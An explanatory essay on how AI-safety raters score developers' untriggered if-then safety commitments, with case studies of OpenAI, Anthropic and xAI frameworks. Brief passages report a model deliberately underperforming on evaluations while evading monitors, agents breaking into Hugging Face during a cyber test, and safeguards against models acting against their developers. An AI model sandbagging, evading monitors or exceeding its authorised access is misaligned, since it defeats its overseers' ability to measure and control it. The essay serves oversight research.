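# Scoring untriggered if-then safety commitments in AI developer ratings

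## If-then safety commitments and the scorecards that rate them

An if-then commitment is a promise by an AI developer of the form "if a model has capability X, then we will do Y". X is a dangerous ability, such as coaching a novice through making a biological weapon. Y is the developer's response, such as adding safeguards, holding back a release or stopping development. Most of the leading AI companies have published these commitments in documents generally called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Outside organizations known as raters grade the companies on safety and publish the grades as scorecards. Raters include safety frameworks in their grading, so they have to decide how much credit to give a promise whose condition has not yet been met.

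Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, credits the term "if-then commitment" to another paper. It defines the term as a commitment that if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and that the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to implement them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a looser definition, which includes any conditional protocol that triggers a specific response when a model reaches a predefined capability level. Under that definition, a company can have an if-then commitment without promising to delay.

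METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve companies' safety frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025). It found that all twelve contain safeguards for deployment, but only nine include conditions for halting deployment and eight include conditions for halting development.

### Trigger, response and fallback

Karnofsky works through one commitment at length, about weapons of mass destruction, and it comes apart into pieces that recur across the companies' frameworks.

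The trigger, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire", is the "if" part, the condition that puts the promised action into force. In the example, a model reaches the trigger when it could advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Karnofsky explains in notes that this person has a college education but no deep expertise, with perhaps $50,000 and six months, and that a "substantial" chance might mean more than 10%.

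The "then" part is the response, which begins with two safeguards. The developer may release the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined user from getting the advice out of it. It may store the model only where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain the weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Both safeguards are hard to achieve. Users keep finding jailbreaks, patterns of dialogue that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes a model refuse.

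The response also includes a fallback. If the safeguards are not ready, the developer must not release or even store the model until they are. Karnofsky adds that this probably means pausing development earlier, once there are warning signs that the trigger is close.

The fallback is the expensive part of the commitment, and it can stay untested even after a model has reached the trigger, because a developer that finishes its safeguards in time never has to delay anything. Something like this happened in 2025. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers announced that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. They applied heightened safeguards as a precaution, and companies released models on those terms. These episodes are decent evidence about whether a company will add safeguards when its own policy calls for them,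 but much weaker evidence about whether it would hold back a finished model for six months while a rival released one. The label "untriggered commitment", meaning a commitment whose trigger no model has yet reached, is therefore slightly imprecise, since a single sentence in a framework can be only partly tested.

If-then commitments also often include a buffer or a competitor clause. Tests of dangerous abilities are nearly always easier than the real task, since testers cannot ask volunteers to build and release a weapon. A developer can allow for this with a buffer, which means acting when test results suggest that the dangerous ability is near, before it is plainly there. A competitor clause lets a developer relax a commitment because rivals do not follow a similar one. Under Karnofsky's sample language, a company may stop adhering if some actor who does not adhere is close to building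 more capable models.

### From one company's policy to law

Karnofsky favors the conditional form because people who disagree about AI can still agree on it. Those who think dangerous models are imminent expect the commitment to produce real safeguards soon, while those who think such models are decades away, or will never come, expect it to require little beyond some testing. The form also helps a company plan, because it can forecast when its models will reach the trigger and hire security staff accordingly.

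Signing an if-then commitment requires little of a company today, so a signature is hard to interpret. The company may have signed in good faith, or it may equally have signed because it does not expect the condition to be met.

METR put forward the idea in 2023, with Karnofsky's help, and Anthropic published the first such policy that September. OpenAI followed before the end of the year and Google DeepMind in the spring of 2024. Governments took up the idea at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, where sixteen companies agreed to the pledges published on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) page. Four more joined later. The signatories agreed to name thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without mitigation, explain how they would keep risks below those thresholds, and say what they would do if a model exceeded them. If no mitigation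 can keep the risk below the threshold, the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

They also promised to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Anyone could check that promise because it had a deadline. Twelve companies have published frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists six signatories that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. The promises inside the frameworks depend on conditions rather than dates, so they have to be checked differently.

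Legislators have since begun to rely on these documents. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show that they comply with the EU's AI Act by signing a Code of Practice, finished in 2025, that calls for a framework. California's SB 53, from the same year, requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. Meanwhile, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026).

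### Capability thresholds and paired indicators

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that a developer names as a trigger. Frameworks usually contain several, because each kind of danger needs its own. The most common thresholds cover help with biological weapons, help with cyberattacks, and the automation of AI research.

Each company writes its own thresholds, and these differ even for what sounds like the same danger. METR compared the 2025 wordings. Anthropic's first weapons threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain such weapons and deploy them. OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry also concerned novices, but it measured the model's help against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind looked for additional expected harm "at severe scale" compared with a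 world without generative AI. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, described an individual with only introductory biology experience. A model could plausibly cross one of these thresholds but not another. So "not yet triggered" depends partly on the model and partly on where the company set its threshold, and a rater who ignores the threshold will end up rewarding companies for setting it high.

Risk managers in older industries have a more exact vocabulary for this, and Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, carry it over to AI. They start from a risk tolerance, the level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. They then define two kinds of measurement:

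- A key risk indicator is a measurable stand-in for the danger. Model capability is the most important one, so a capability threshold is a threshold on a key risk indicator.
- A key control indicator is a measurable stand-in for how well the safeguards work. The number of successful jailbreaks per month would be one.

Each risk indicator threshold is paired with a control indicator threshold, following Karnofsky's if-then logic. When the risk indicator reaches its threshold, the control indicator must meet its own. If the developer cannot achieve that, it pauses development.

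Let $k$ be the reading on the risk indicator, $c$ the reading on the control indicator (higher meaning better protection), and $R(k, c)$ the estimated risk, which rises with $k$ and falls with $c$. Let $T$ be the risk tolerance. For a capability threshold $k^*$, the matching control threshold $c^*$ is the smallest $c$ for which $R(k^*, c) \le T$. Any two of $T$, $k^*$ and $c^*$ determine the third. Protection that is just enough at $k^*$ will be too weak once models move well past it, so a framework needs a new pair of thresholds for each higher level of capability.

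Campos and colleagues give a made-up example. If a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, the developer must maintain "security level 3", a grade of protection against theft of the weights, to keep the risk of economic damage on the scale of $500 million below 1% per year. A rater could assess such a commitment in detail because the trigger is a number, the response is a standard that an outsider can audit, and the stated tolerance lets a sceptic argue that level 3 is not enough.

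Real frameworks fall short of this. In the assessment by Stelling and colleagues, all twelve companies score below 25% on defining their risk tolerance, often because they use words like "severe" or "acceptable" without giving them a measurable meaning. Without $T$, outsiders cannot tell whether the promised safeguards would be adequate, even if the company delivered all of them. However, Campos and colleagues acknowledge that tying a benchmark score to a quantity of real-world risk is still difficult with current methods.

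### The raters

The Future of Life Institute, an independent nonprofit, publishes the *AI Safety Index*, which gives companies letter grades from A to F. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts judged nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, one of which is safety frameworks. Anthropic came first overall, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

SaferAI, a French AI risk management nonprofit, assesses only the frameworks. Its researchers, Stelling and colleagues, scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24%.

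AI Lab Watch is a one-person project by Zach Stein-Perlman. In 2025 he replaced an older scorecard with a new one, which he announced in *I made a new safety scorecard*. The new scorecard gives percentage scores for a company's conduct, covering much more than its framework. AI Lab Watch also keeps a separate list of the commitments companies have made. Stein-Perlman has urged companies to make their promises conditional on warning signs and to distinguish plans from binding commitments.

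These scorecards can disagree sharply. SaferAI gives Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, while AI Lab Watch gave Meta 5% and Google DeepMind 20%. Stelling and colleagues attribute the gap to what each rater measures. Meta's framework is fairly explicit on paper, and the other scorecards also count things like published safety research. Stein-Perlman is uneasy about the figures. In the discussion under his *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, he describes the scorecard as mostly a collection of information, though he thinks the numbers are much better than nothing. One reader there asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% is supposed to mean. That is a fair question about any scorecard, and it is hardest to answer for commitments that have never been triggered.

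### The scoring problem

Suppose two companies publish the same commitment: "If a model can guide a novice in making a biological weapon, we will not release it until our safeguards hold." The first company's board has agreed to accept a long delay, and its engineers are already building the safeguards. The second company copied the sentence from the first company's website. Until a model reaches the trigger, neither company has to withhold a model, and a rater who reads the two frameworks will give them equal marks.

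Stelling and colleagues take frameworks at face value. They acknowledge that they may therefore overrate a company that makes detailed commitments but follows through poorly, or underrate one that does good work but writes little of it down. They write that outsiders cannot tell these cases apart without independent audits. Bengio and colleagues find that outside checks on whether developers follow their frameworks remain limited, because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and there is no standard audit.

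Waiting to see whether a company keeps its word works for an ordinary promise but works badly for an if-then commitment. A well-placed trigger marks roughly the point at which a model could do serious harm, so the first direct evidence of compliance arrives together with the danger. If the company breaks the promise and publishes the weights, or loses them to a thief, a lower grade the following quarter will not bring them back. Scorecard users also need grades before the trigger, when regulators look for gaps in the rules, investors price their exposure, and other businesses decide whose models to build on. The company itself needs them then too, because it has the most reason to care about its grade while it can still improve its safeguards. A rater who gives full marks during that period may be rewarding copied text, while one who withholds all marks until the trigger gives no credit to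 a company that has already begun the work.

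## Deciding whether a commitment has been triggered

A rater who wants to know what an untested commitment is worth first has to establish that it is untested. Companies seldom announce outright that a model has crossed a capability threshold. More often they say that they cannot rule it out, or that the threshold does not apply to this kind of model. Five statuses cover the cases that have come up so far:

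- *Not reached*: the developer finds that none of its models meets the trigger, and no public evidence contradicts it.
- *Reached and acted on*: the developer finds that a model meets the trigger and carries out the promised response.
- *Precautionary*: the developer applies the promised safeguards without finding that the model crossed the threshold.
- *Disputed*: published evidence suggests that a model met the trigger, but the developer denies it or says that the commitment does not apply.
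- *Withdrawn first*: the developer removes the commitment before any model reaches the trigger.

A developer that admitted meeting a trigger but did not act on its commitment would need a sixth status. In practice, such a developer can nearly always argue that the commitment did not apply, which makes the case disputed.

"Not reached" can mean far below the threshold or just below it. OpenAI placed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, below its "High" threshold for cybersecurity, but expected its models to cross that threshold in the near future. In February, Anthropic (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. It added that ruling this out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version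 3.0, which dropped its promise to pause, so the status of that promise changed from "not reached" to "withdrawn first".

### Safeguards applied as a precaution

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter protections as a precaution, before determining whether the model needed them. Its policy sorted protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Every earlier model had run under ASL-2, which involves training the model to refuse dangerous requests and defending its weights against opportunistic thieves. Opus 4 was released under ASL-3, which is meant to withstand sophisticated attackers who do not work for a state. Classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers began blocking a narrow class of weapons-related material. More than 100 security controls protected the weights, including early limits on how fast data could leave Anthropic's systems. According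 to *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic had decided to prepare for ASL-3 while its latest model still did not require it.

Anthropic's policy required it to upgrade its protections if a model reached a threshold, and also if it had "not yet determined" that the model was far enough below one. Read literally, that makes uncertainty part of the trigger, so Opus 4 met it and the policy required the upgrade. But Anthropic described the step as proactive, and said it might lift the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold. "Precautionary" is the safer label because nobody had found that the model had the dangerous ability, but a rater should note that Anthropic had less choice than the word suggests.

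OpenAI did something similar in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, which carries out tasks for users. It treated the launch as High in biology and chemistry and activated the matching safeguards, while saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release only for a model that crosses the threshold. If a model merely appears likely to cross it, OpenAI promises to start work on safeguards. OpenAI therefore did more than its framework required, which is harder to say of Anthropic.

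Press coverage tends to omit this distinction. Fortune (2025) described ChatGPT agent as the first product OpenAI had classified as having a "high" capability for biorisk, and said this meant the model could give novices meaningful help. A rater who relied on that article would record a finding that OpenAI never made.

In February 2026 OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity, and again said it was acting without definitive evidence. This launch also led to a dispute over safeguards. At the High level for cybersecurity, the framework requires safeguards against misuse by outsiders and, when OpenAI uses the model internally on a large scale, against the model itself acting against OpenAI's wishes. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI conceded its measures might not appear to meet the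 required standard. OpenAI called the wording ambiguous and read it as requiring the internal safeguards only for a model that could also work autonomously for long stretches, an ability it had no robust way to evaluate.

The framework's wording lends that reading some support. Its table mentions long-range autonomy in the description of the risk, but the requirement in the next column doesn't include that condition. Two outside critics whom Gallagher cites, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the language was not ambiguous. A rater can therefore mark the misuse safeguards as precautionary and the internal safeguards as disputed, although both belong to the same threshold and the same launch.

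### OpenAI's first Critical model

The level above High in OpenAI's framework is Critical. In cybersecurity, a model reaches it if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal. The required response is much more demanding than at High. OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

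On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, an unreleased model. It paused internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet a stricter set of security controls. On September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI designated the model as Critical. Expert testers had watched it break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, using previously unknown flaws. OpenAI judged its safeguards sufficient for release, and Astra came out on September 3. In under a month, the commitment had gone from being applied as a precaution to being triggered and acted on.

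Whether OpenAI kept the promise to halt is less clear. On August 18, OpenAI reported in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that some Astra training and evaluations already met the new requirements, while a significant number of workloads remained paused. None of these posts describes a complete halt. OpenAI could reply that the promise bound it only until it had specified adequate controls, and that it specified them within days. But it had not published a Critical standard in advance, so outsiders have nothing to compare those controls with. OpenAI also wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model became Critical. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), the company was still rewriting it on August 18.

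Raters also need to check the reason for a delay before counting it as a response to a trigger. OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks that summer, including some of Astra's, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. It attributes the two-week pause to a separate incident, in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. That pause is evidence that OpenAI will stop work after an accident, but it should not count as the response to the Critical trigger. The fairest entry for the trigger is "reached and acted on" for the added safeguards and "disputed" for the halt.

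### xAI's limit on dishonesty

Most triggers require some interpretation, but xAI published one with a numerical threshold. In its framework of August 20, 2025, xAI said its criterion for deploying a model was a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK (xAI, 2025). This benchmark compares a model's answers to neutral questions with its answers under pressure to lie. As an if-then commitment, the criterion means that if a model lies at least half the time on MASK, xAI will not deploy it.

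Six days later, xAI published the *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), the safety report for a coding model available through partners and a paid interface for businesses. The model's dishonesty rate was 71.9%. xAI wrote that the results did "not currently pose serious concerns", because it intended the model for coding and did not expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. Elsewhere in the card, xAI said it ran the honesty test because customers could use the model for general-purpose chat.

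xAI did not contest the measurement or mention the 50% limit in the card. Its framework did leave room for exceptions. It allowed that for a particular "type of release" the benefits might outweigh the risks that a benchmark had identified, and gave the example of releasing a model with cyberattack skills to trusted defenders. xAI could have argued that a coding model qualified, but it did not do so in the card. Gallagher objects that loss of control is arguably a greater risk when a model acts as an agent, as coding models do. It may also be true that MASK is a poor guide to catastrophic risk, but xAI chose it. The status is "disputed", and the evidence against xAI is about as strong as public evidence gets.

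The limit's later history shows how much a numerical trigger depends on how the developer runs and grades the test. Microsoft Azure's *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* reports a dishonesty rate of 47% when the model reasons before answering and 63% when it does not, so whether it meets the one-in-two limit depends on the setting. xAI (2025) kept that limit in its December framework, but the June 2026 framework (xAI, 2026) does not include it. The following month, xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) reported a rate of 0.67%. This figure is not comparable with the 71.9% because it comes from a regraded version of the test that does not count answers as lies when the model is obviously playing a role. xAI now treats the result as a release indicator "rather than a pass/fail result".

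A rater has to judge each release against the version of the framework in force that day. The limit was in force when xAI released the coding model, so dropping it in 2026 does not change the 2025 case to "withdrawn first".

### Several statuses in one framework

A status belongs to one trigger and one response on a given date, and a single framework can contain nearly all of them. In May 2025 Anthropic's policy had a safeguard tier in force as a precaution, a higher tier that the company had ruled out for Opus 4, and a promise to pause that nothing had tested. OpenAI's framework looked like this around the time of Astra's release:

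| Trigger | Promised response | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | Misuse safeguards and security controls | Precautionary since July 2025 |
| Cybersecurity, High | Misuse safeguards and security controls | Precautionary in February 2026; OpenAI later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High |
| Cybersecurity, High | Safeguards against a misaligned model in large-scale internal use | Disputed in February 2026 |
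| Cybersecurity, Critical | Safeguards during development | Reached and acted on, September 2026 |
| Cybersecurity, Critical | Halt until a Critical standard exists | Disputed |
| AI self-improvement, High | Security controls | Not reached in February 2026 |
| Biology or self-improvement, Critical | Halt until a Critical standard exists | Not reached by any model before Astra |

Giving this framework one overall status would be wrong for half the entries in the table, whether the rater called it tested because of its safeguards or untested because of its promises to halt.

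### Who decides that a model has crossed the threshold

In nearly all these cases, the developer itself decided whether the commitment had been triggered. It can influence the result in at least three ways, even when it acts in good faith.

The developer picks the tests that determine whether a commitment has been triggered. OpenAI sets in advance the scores that indicate a model may have reached a threshold, and an internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases of whether the framework covers a model. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had replaced the placeholder tasks specified in its policy with a different evaluation of autonomy, which it considered stronger. Gallagher describes a dispute at Google over whether new tests were due. Google had promised to run new evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released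 a new version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then added that Google had run additional ones.

The developer also decides how much effort to put into getting the model to show its full ability, which evaluators call elicitation. OpenAI promises to test versions of its models that rarely refuse, at their most capable settings and with the best available supporting software. It still treats the results of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do. Anthropic found that some of its 2024 evaluations lacked basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several attempts, though it thought it was unlikely to have greatly underestimated the models' abilities.

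Suppose a determined attacker could get performance $\theta$ out of a model, and the developer measures $m = \theta - g$, where $g \ge 0$ is the shortfall from weak elicitation. The developer declares the trigger reached when $m$ is at or above the threshold $m^*$. If the test tracks the real danger, a measurement at or above $m^*$ means that $\theta$ is also at or above it, but a measurement below $m^*$ establishes only that $\theta < m^* + g$. With a threshold of 60 and a shortfall of 15, a model that scores 50 has a real ability of 65 and has already crossed the threshold. Raters should therefore trust "reached" more than "not reached", unless the developer can show that $g$ is small. A developer can allow for the shortfall by acting once $m \ge m^* - b$, where the buffer $b$ is at least as large as $g$. When a company says that it "cannot rule out" a capability, it is applying a buffer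 without stating its size.

The model may also contribute to the shortfall. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with Astra, reports that the model could deliberately underperform in evaluations without detection when testers gave it adversarial instructions to evade its monitors. OpenAI does not report Astra doing this unprompted. Still, a low score from a model with this ability is weaker evidence than a low score used to be.

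Finally, the developer interprets the result. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group weighs the test scores with the other evidence, and company leaders can accept or reject its recommendation. This judgment can be cautious. The company designated Astra as Critical even though the Critical threshold refers to "many" hardened systems and the expert assessments that OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. But commercial pressure mostly favors less cautious judgments. In remarks that Gallagher quotes, Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He does not believe that Anthropic made unreasonable calls as a result. Outsiders have little way of confirming that, which is also a problem for Anthropic if he is right.

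### What outsiders can check

Documents are the easiest place to start. Anthropic lists every version of its policy with its effective date and provides marked-up changes for half of them, so a rater can find the wording that applied when a model came out. Small changes in wording can matter. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that its threshold for AI speeding up research meant doubling the rate of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. A model could plausibly double productivity well before it doubled the rate of progress.

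A rater can next turn to the model card to compare the published scores with the threshold and check whether the developer tested the model it released. For Grok Code Fast 1, xAI ran its honesty test on the final version but its tests of weapons knowledge and hacking on a slightly earlier one. If the trigger is a public benchmark and the model is on sale, outsiders can rerun the test. They can also try to break the safeguards to learn whether a precautionary response is real, even if nobody settles whether the model needed it.

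Outsiders can see much less before release. OpenAI promises to publish its capability results and its reasoning for major deployments, but it may summarize or redact them, and it brings in outside evaluators only when deeper testing is feasible and OpenAI considers it warranted. Outsiders also cannot see a training run stop, and everything in the account of Astra's paused workloads comes from OpenAI, through its own posts or its briefings to reporters. It would help if raters recorded who made each finding, so that readers of a scorecard could tell "not reached, according to the developer" from "not reached, confirmed by an outside evaluator."

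### Pauses that depend on rivals

Some triggers depend on other companies' behavior and very little on what a model can do. The Decoder reported that OpenAI proposed an international body that could slow AI development in June 2026, a few days after Anthropic called for the option to pause. Google DeepMind's chief executive has also said he would support a pause. According to the Future of Life Institute, all these offers come with heavy conditions: several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, would have to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. No company offers to pause first, and the proposals leave open what would start a pause, what would end it and who would decide.

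The conditions of these promises may never be met. The chance that every party agrees can be no higher than the chance that the most reluctant one does, so if one necessary company or government has a 5% chance of agreeing, the condition has at most a 5% chance of being met. Now suppose that every company promises to pause if all the others pause. They all keep their word if they all pause, but they also keep it if none of them does, because then nobody's condition has been met. The industry is starting from the position in which nobody has paused.

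The people making these offers acknowledge the difficulty. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier" by late July, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The Decoder lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signatories. The petition states that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and that the tools to coordinate a slowdown do not yet exist. A condition that requires verifying that rivals have stopped cannot be met until somebody builds a way to do so. OpenAI slowed its own training a few weeks later without waiting for anyone, which shows that a company can bear a delay of weeks alone but is little evidence about a pause of a year.

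A rater can file these offers under "not reached", as long as the entry also records that the company cannot meet the condition by itself. An offer would become testable if it named the companies that must join, the evidence that would count as stopping, a common start date and a body to declare that the conditions have been met. A company that refused to stop after such a declaration would have broken its promise.

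## What current scorecards give credit for

Companies' scores today depend little on whether a commitment is untriggered, kept or disputed. Raters mostly grade what a company has written down or what it is doing now, and none of the three main raters publishes a rule for scoring untriggered commitments. The same commitment can earn a company a good mark from one rater and no credit from another.

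Early on, a company could lose points for not having published its promises. *AI safety policies*, a university scorecard from the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, gave Google DeepMind 75%. The company lost points mainly under "responsible capability scaling", the heading for if-then commitments, because it was still preparing its policy. Publishing one would presumably have recovered some of those points, long before anyone could know whether the company would follow it.

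### SaferAI

Before SaferAI limited its ratings to published frameworks, its first rating system, from 2024, covered every public document, including research papers and the safety reports that accompany models. SaferAI's *Towards quantitative AI risk management* found every company far from the "strong" range, which was above 4 on a scale that ran up to 5.

SaferAI later narrowed the evidence it counts for three reasons. A framework formally commits a company to keep doing something, while a model card may only record what it did once. Large companies also publish more than small ones, and model cards vary in detail even within one company. SaferAI gives the example of open-ended red teaming, in which testers attack a model to find dangers nobody has listed in advance. Anthropic described doing this in 2022, but if its current framework doesn't include the practice, outsiders cannot tell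 whether it was a passing experiment. That worry is reasonable, but the result is that a company gets credit for a promise it has never had to keep and none for good work it has not promised to repeat.

Each of the 65 criteria has a checklist. A researcher compares the framework with the list and picks one of seven marks:

- 0%: the framework does not mention the subject.
- 10%: it barely acknowledges the subject.
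- 25%: it covers part of the subject, with few details.
- 50%: it covers the subject moderately well, with important gaps.
- 75%: it goes into substantial detail, with minor gaps.
- 90%: its coverage is excellent and comprehensive.
- 100%: it meets the highest possible standard.

Two more researchers check the marks for consistency across companies. SaferAI then uses weighted averages to combine the marks into scores for four dimensions, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance.

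The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) reproduces an earlier set of SaferAI's marks, which shows how the averaging works. xAI got 90%, 75% and 50% on three equally weighted criteria about defining a risk tolerance, an average of about 72%. That average counted for 80% of its mark for setting a tolerance. The other 20% was for how the company had arrived at the tolerance. xAI got zero for that, so its mark was 57%, compared with 7% for Anthropic. xAI scored higher because it had put its tolerance partly into numbers, and SaferAI did not have to judge whether xAI would act on them. When SaferAI later assessed a revised xAI framework, the mark was 13%.

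In the assessment of all twelve frameworks, Anthropic scores 34%, the average of 26% for identification, 21% for analysis, 41% for treatment and 49% for governance. OpenAI scores 33%, and the median company scores 18%. SaferAI also calculates that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best provision for each criterion from any of the twelve frameworks. A company could reach that score by copying the text of those provisions, without changing anything else it does.

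SaferAI marks companies down for hedging. "We may consider" scores lower than "we will", because a framework is supposed to settle in advance what a company will do. On some criteria, a company can make up for soft wording by bringing in outside auditors, who can check its practice however its public commitments are worded. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, has said that Google scored comparatively low despite good safety research because its policies contain few solid commitments.

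#### The criterion on halting development

One criterion directly covers the fallback in an if-then commitment. To score well, a company needs a clear policy of pausing development if it cannot achieve the required safeguards. No company scores more than 50%.

| Company | Mark | Promise | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 50% | Halt further development at the Critical level | Does not cover withdrawing a released model |
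| Anthropic (May 2025 policy) | 50% | Pause training of more capable models; withdraw a model as a last resort | Softer wording on deployment |
| Meta | 50% | Stop development if safeguards fail | Applies only if the model would "uniquely enable" a threat |
| xAI | 50% | "May temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" | Heavily hedged |
| The other eight | 25% or less | Unclear or not binding | |

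xAI's "may" gets the same mark as OpenAI's promise to halt, which is hard to square with SaferAI's rule about discretionary language. Part of the trouble is the scale, which has no step between 25% and 50%. The marks are also easy to misread. A 50% here means that the framework covers the subject moderately well, and it is not an estimate that the company has an even chance of stopping. Anthropic has since dropped its promise, so its mark describes a policy no longer in force.

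Halting also counts for little in the total score. In the 2025 figures, setting a risk tolerance makes up 35% of the risk analysis dimension. The other 65%, which is about 16% of the total score, covers halting, risk indicators, control indicators and the link between those two kinds of indicator. If SaferAI has kept this split and weights the four parts equally, halting is worth about 4% of the total.

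#### What a text-only score misses

A company that broke its promise to halt would not lose those four points, as long as it did not change the wording. SaferAI's score for xAI shows this with a different promise. xAI gets 75% for committing to disclose its risk assessments, yet SaferAI notes in the same paper that xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share evaluation results. SaferAI presents this as a limitation of its method and deducts nothing. By the same logic, OpenAI's mark for halting would not have changed when Astra reached the Critical threshold, whether OpenAI paused some of its work on the model, as it did, or continued all of it.

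SaferAI also checks only whether a commitment exists, so even a threshold set too high to be useful earns marks.

Both limitations favor companies that are far from their triggers. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score goes to a company outside the five that SaferAI considers leaders in capability (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta). G42, whose framework SaferAI helped write, gets 90% for describing the security its models will need at each level of capability, while OpenAI gets 10%. SaferAI suggests that the leaders could learn from such companies, but also that smaller developers can publish ambitious documents more easily because they face less pressure to carry them out. Both explanations may be right, and readers cannot tell them apart from a score based on text.

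These marks are somewhat dated. They predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, and according to the Future of Life Institute, SaferAI updated its analysis in July 2026.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute has reviewers grade companies, whereas SaferAI calculates its scores. The institute's staff collect company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and send each company a 35-question survey. Five of the nine companies answered the 2026 survey. The staff sort the evidence into grading sheets, and each reviewer gives letter grades in the domains that match their expertise.

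Reviewers decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within a domain, so one may focus on promises to halt and another on audits. The institute averages their grades for each domain, on a scale from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and then averages the domains. Safety Frameworks is one of six domains, so improving from a C to a B in it would raise a company's overall score by about 0.17, roughly half the distance between a C and a C+.

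For that domain, the institute uses SaferAI's four dimensions as its indicators and draws on evidence from SaferAI, but its own reviewers assign the scores. Two other domains exclude promises by definition. Risk Assessment covers "implemented assessments, not stated commitments", such as tests for hacking ability that a company has run. Current Harms covers safety results, including how models perform on benchmarks and how well safeguards withstand attacks. An untriggered promise to halt can therefore help a company's Safety Frameworks grade, and perhaps its Existential Safety grade, for which reviewers look at published strategies, but it should not affect the Risk Assessment grade.

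The summer 2026 grades appear below, next to the framework grades from the Future of Life Institute's winter 2025 edition.

| Company | Safety Frameworks, winter 2025 | Safety Frameworks, summer 2026 | Risk Assessment, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C+ |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D+ |
| xAI | D+ | D | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | F |
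| Alibaba Cloud | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F |

In the summer 2026 grades, every company's grade for its framework is within one step of its grade for the assessments it has carried out. This may mean that companies with detailed frameworks also tend to do the testing, which would support raters who take frameworks at face value. But the reviewers know these companies, and a good or bad impression from one domain could easily carry over into another. Testing a model is also a much smaller sacrifice than halting its development, so a company that reliably does the tests might still refuse to stop.

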